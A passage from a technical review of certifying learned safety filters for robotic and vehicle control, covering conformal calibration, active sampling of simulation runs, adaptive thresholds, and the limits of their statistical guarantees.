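| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
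| Threshold q | 1.61 | 2.37 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.16 | none |
| Runs with a violation | 8% | 22% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 46% |

The network with the highest threshold had the most violations, and stricter quantiles did not steadily reduce them. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that a high threshold makes the safe policy take over in unfamiliar states, because during training it took over only when danger was close. With only 50 runs per network, chance also affects the counts. The best network failed once, which shows only that its violation rate is below about 9%, with 95% confidence.

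Combining all five networks gave a violation rate of 4%, close to that of the best single network. The combined filter approves an action if any network's corrected score is positive, so its decision depends only on the highest score. Each corrected score has a 6% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the five is too high can reach 30%. The second phase is a better basis for trusting the combined filter because it tests the filter as a whole.

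In larger systems, the necessary correction can still be small. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, trained networks whose value combines safety with task cost, and checked each with 300,000 samples. Positive values mean safe. The thresholds, with certified safety levels in parentheses, were 0 for a boat with two variables (99.9%), 0.04 for a pursuit problem with eight (99%), and 0.09 for five agents with twenty (99.9%). Half of the twenty variables are the positions of the agents' goals, so the last problem is easier than its size suggests.

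Givens and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the residual of the safety equation instead of using simulated runs. From 200,000 random states and times, they estimate a bound that the residual stays within in at least 99% of cases, then raise the threshold as if the bound held everywhere. For a quadrotor with 13 variables, the filter then rejected 7.1% of the state space with their own network and 12.4% with DeepReach.

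They do not present this as a formal certificate, and the remaining 1% can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a cart rolled towards a failure at the start of its track, and the network's residual was zero except on one metre. On a 200-metre track, that metre is 0.5% of the length, which is less than the remaining 1%, so the estimated bound would be zero. The threshold would not change, even though the network mislabels almost the whole track. Simulated runs would reveal the mistake immediately.

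### Choosing which states to simulate

Random sampling spends most of its runs on states whose label is obvious. Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, choose each new run according to where the current model is most likely to be wrong:

1. Fit a statistical model of the policy's value to 40 runs, using the learned network as a starting point.
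2. Draw a large pool of random states without simulating them.
3. Give each state in the pool an estimated error, which is highest near the predicted boundary.
4. Compare these estimates with the model's actual errors on a separate set of simulated states, and use conformal prediction to raise them until they cover the actual errors with high probability.
5. Simulate the state with the highest estimate, refit the model, and return to step 3. Stop when every estimate in the pool is below a cutoff.

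The bound on the final error rate depends on how many of the chosen states were needed to determine the model. If a few are enough and the model still passes on the whole pool, it is unlikely to have just memorised its data. The guarantee covers both false-safe and false-unsafe states and allows the boundary to change shape, whereas a boundary set by a threshold can only follow a contour of the original network.

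In the tests, one drone overtakes another on the way to a gate. The system has 12 variables, but each test varied only two to four of them. The new method used fewer runs than Lin and Bansal's iterative correction, and fewer than three of the four versions of the method that allows failures. The fourth version used fewer runs than the new method but rejected more safe states. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the new method needs at most about 250 runs with two variables. The iterative correction needs 133 runs per batch and gives a weaker bound, 5% instead of about 2%.

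The guarantee does not take unusually few runs, since 149 random runs without a failure would also limit the violation rate to 2% with 95% confidence. Active sampling, which chooses states near the boundary, took about as many runs as random sampling but tended to make the set more accurate, with fewer errors of both kinds. This comparison leaves out the random seeds for which the method had not stopped after 70 chosen runs. To keep the number of runs low, Deglurkar and colleagues had to lower the confidence from 95% to 90% with three variables and to 85% with four.

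### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified failure rate of 0.1% applies to states drawn in the same way as the test states. It doesn't identify which states fail, so any accepted state may be one of them. If the robot visits the failing states 50 times as often as the test did, the failure rate can rise to 5%.

Using a filter makes such a shift likely. Lin and Bansal test the safe policy by running it from states throughout the accepted set. In operation, the task policy acts until the score approaches the threshold, so the safe policy usually takes over in the lowest-scoring accepted states, where failures tend to be most common. Testing the complete filtered system, as Tabbara and colleagues do in their second phase, removes this mismatch, but each new task policy requires a new test.

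Other people and vehicles cause a similar problem. Hu tested the car against an opponent trained to deceive it, which is a demanding test, but the 99.21% figure applies only to that opponent. The time horizon also matters because a run that would fail after 11 seconds passes a 10-second test.

No number of simulated runs can reveal an error in the simulator. If the real brakes are 10% weaker than the simulated ones, the real car can hit the wall even if all 13,809 simulated runs succeed. Givens and colleagues build in some tolerance for such errors by training the residual to stay below −ε instead of zero. In two aircraft problems, they made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. Collision rates stayed about the same until the speeds were off by roughly ε, so ε = 0.05 tolerated an error of about 5%. A larger ε made the learned set less accurate.

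Formal verification can provide a guarantee for every state rather than for most states. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) proves that a backup policy never leaves a certified set. But the proof uses a neural network in place of the real dynamics, so the guarantee also depends on how accurately the network models them.

### Changing the threshold during operation

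When conditions differ from those in the simulator, a filter can learn from its own prediction errors. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, call their version adaptive conformal filtering. At each step, it does the following:

1. Record the critic's score for the action the agent takes.
2. After the action, compute the target of the 2019 equation from the measured margin and the score of the new state. If the original score was higher than the target, store the difference as an error.
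3. Add a high quantile of all stored errors to the threshold for the next action.
4. If the latest error exceeded the quantile in use at the time, count it as a miss and make the quantile stricter. Otherwise relax it slightly.

The last step adjusts αₜ, the share of errors that the quantile may leave uncovered:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. After many misses, αₜ becomes so low that the filter switches to the safe policy regardless of the score.

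Under this rule, the long-run share of misses approaches α, even if conditions keep changing. If α₁ = 0.2, the share over 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of the target, but over 100 steps it can be off by as much as 17. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It permits individual misses and doesn't certify that the safe policy is safe.

The filter was tested on two simulated cars that rely on camera images. The next table gives the average number of steps per run in which the learned safety value was below the required level. Runs lasted about 600 steps for the simple car and 1,000 for the benchmark car. Where speed and steering were changed, they varied at random around the values used in training.

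| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Simple car, changed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Simple car, changed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Simple car, both changed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Benchmark car | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

The simple car still reached its goal in every run, although the adaptive filter used the safe policy more often than the fixed one. The benchmark car averaged 5.9 goals without a filter and 1.2 with either filter, so most of that loss came from filtering itself.

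The table counts low scores rather than collisions, and the scores come from the same network that the filter is supposed to check. The guarantee has the same weakness, because an error in step 2 is the Bellman residual along the agent's path, the mismatch between the network's scores before and after an action. This residual can be zero even when the scores are badly wrong.

In the countdown example with γ = 0.99, the exact solution of the 2019 equation gives a doomed state with margin 20 a score of 1.16. As the agent moves towards failure, each score is exactly consistent with the next, so the filter records no errors. If the required safety value is 0.1, the filter is first triggered about 15 steps before the failure, when no action can prevent it.

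An error of this kind becomes visible only when it causes harm. A car's first mistake may be a fatal crash, and a low average error rate does not prevent that. Driving differs in this way from weather forecasting, where each mistake does little harm, forecasters can learn from it, and average accuracy is what matters. Even a target of one miss in 10,000 steps allows 100 misses in a million steps, and the theorem does not restrict when they occur. Also, once the filter has replaced an action, nobody can observe whether the original would have caused a failure.

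Adaptation is most useful when a problem gradually reduces the safety margin, as when worn brakes slow a car less than predicted at every stop. If the scores stay consistent until it is too late to prevent a failure, designers have to find such failures beforehand in simulation, where crashes do no harm, although the simulator may be wrong.
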